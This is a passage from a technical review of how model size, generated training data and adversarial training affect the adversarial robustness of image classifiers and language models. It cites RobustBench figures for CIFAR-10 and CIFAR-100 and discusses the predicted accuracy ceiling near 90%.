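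By this standard, the best earlier model, with 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%, was too large for its compute budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and reached 71.59%. With a larger budget and 300 million generated images, they reached 73.71%. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in limits on their Lipschitz constants, this was still the best result in October 2026. Bunzel's comparison ranks another model higher, at 75.28%, but RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists a stronger attack that lowers that model's accuracy to 73.10%.

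Unlike the models in most of the theory, a network in these experiments with 6 million parameters and 100 million training images is not overparameterized, because it has far fewer parameters than examples. In the runs behind the formula, each network also sees nearly every image only once. Its loss on the next image is therefore a fair estimate of its robust loss on new generated images, and the usual gap between training and test loss cannot develop. The remaining error comes from the difference between generated and real images and from whatever the network has not learned. This may be why large amounts of generated data work so well against robust overfitting.

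The RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 allow a rougher comparison across published models. Each of the first two rows of the table comes from a single paper that used the same method at three network sizes, and the last row comes from a later paper that used a better image generator. The networks have about 11, 37 and 267 million parameters.

| Generated training images | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
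|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 20 or 50 million, better generator | not listed | 67.31% | 70.69% |

In both of the first two rows, the largest network scores about 7.5 points higher than the smallest. Using a hundred times as many images adds 2 or 3 points at each network size. The better generator, combined with other training changes, adds 4 or 5 points with fewer images. The first batch of extra data matters much more than later ones. In another pair of leaderboard entries, the largest of these architectures reaches 57.14% without extra images and 65.87% with them.

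Increasing model size or data improves robust accuracy less as models and datasets grow. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model required. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and only 500 training images for each, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%, even with 50 million generated images.

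Image generators can also help through their internal representations. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers on 1, 20 or 50 million generated CIFAR-10 images and aligns the classifiers' internal representations with the generator's. This consistently improved robustness, including on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### Why the limit on CIFAR-10 is below 100%

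Part of the predicted limit comes from invalid images in the benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the limit from the scaling formula. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognizable or made it look like an object of another class. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

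The human figures come from only three people, all of whom worked on the study, but they cast doubt on the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the true class. CIFAR-10 images from different classes are at least 0.212 apart in $\ell_\infty$, nearly seven times the radius, but this is only the distance between existing photographs. An altered picture of a deer can look like a horse without being close to any photograph of a horse in the data set. A perfectly robust classifier at this radius would have to label such a picture "deer", which most people would call a mistake.

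### Evidence outside small images

Language models also benefit from size if they are adversarially trained. Howe and colleagues (2024) found that larger language models respond substantially better to this training than smaller ones. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much compute it takes to reduce the attack success rate on spam classifiers to at most 10% while keeping accuracy on unaltered messages within 2 points of its starting value. Larger models reached this target with less compute relative to the amount used in their original training. But no model of any size reached it after training against a weaker attack.

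*On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) finds a comparable result in models that search for relevant documents. Their robustness improved predictably with both model size and the amount of data after adversarial training, but followed no clear trend without it.

Some studies report that larger models are more robust even without adversarial training, but they often measure something other than worst-case robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the average attack success rate on vision models by about 13 points. The average covers random perturbations, geometric masks, common image corruptions and artistic renderings of objects. None of these tests involves searching for the worst input within a given radius, so a model can do well on all of them and still have a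 high robust test loss.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that using more computation when answering a question can make models that handle both images and text much more robust, provided that their training already enables them to follow security instructions on attacked inputs. As with larger size, the benefit depends on what the model has learned in training.
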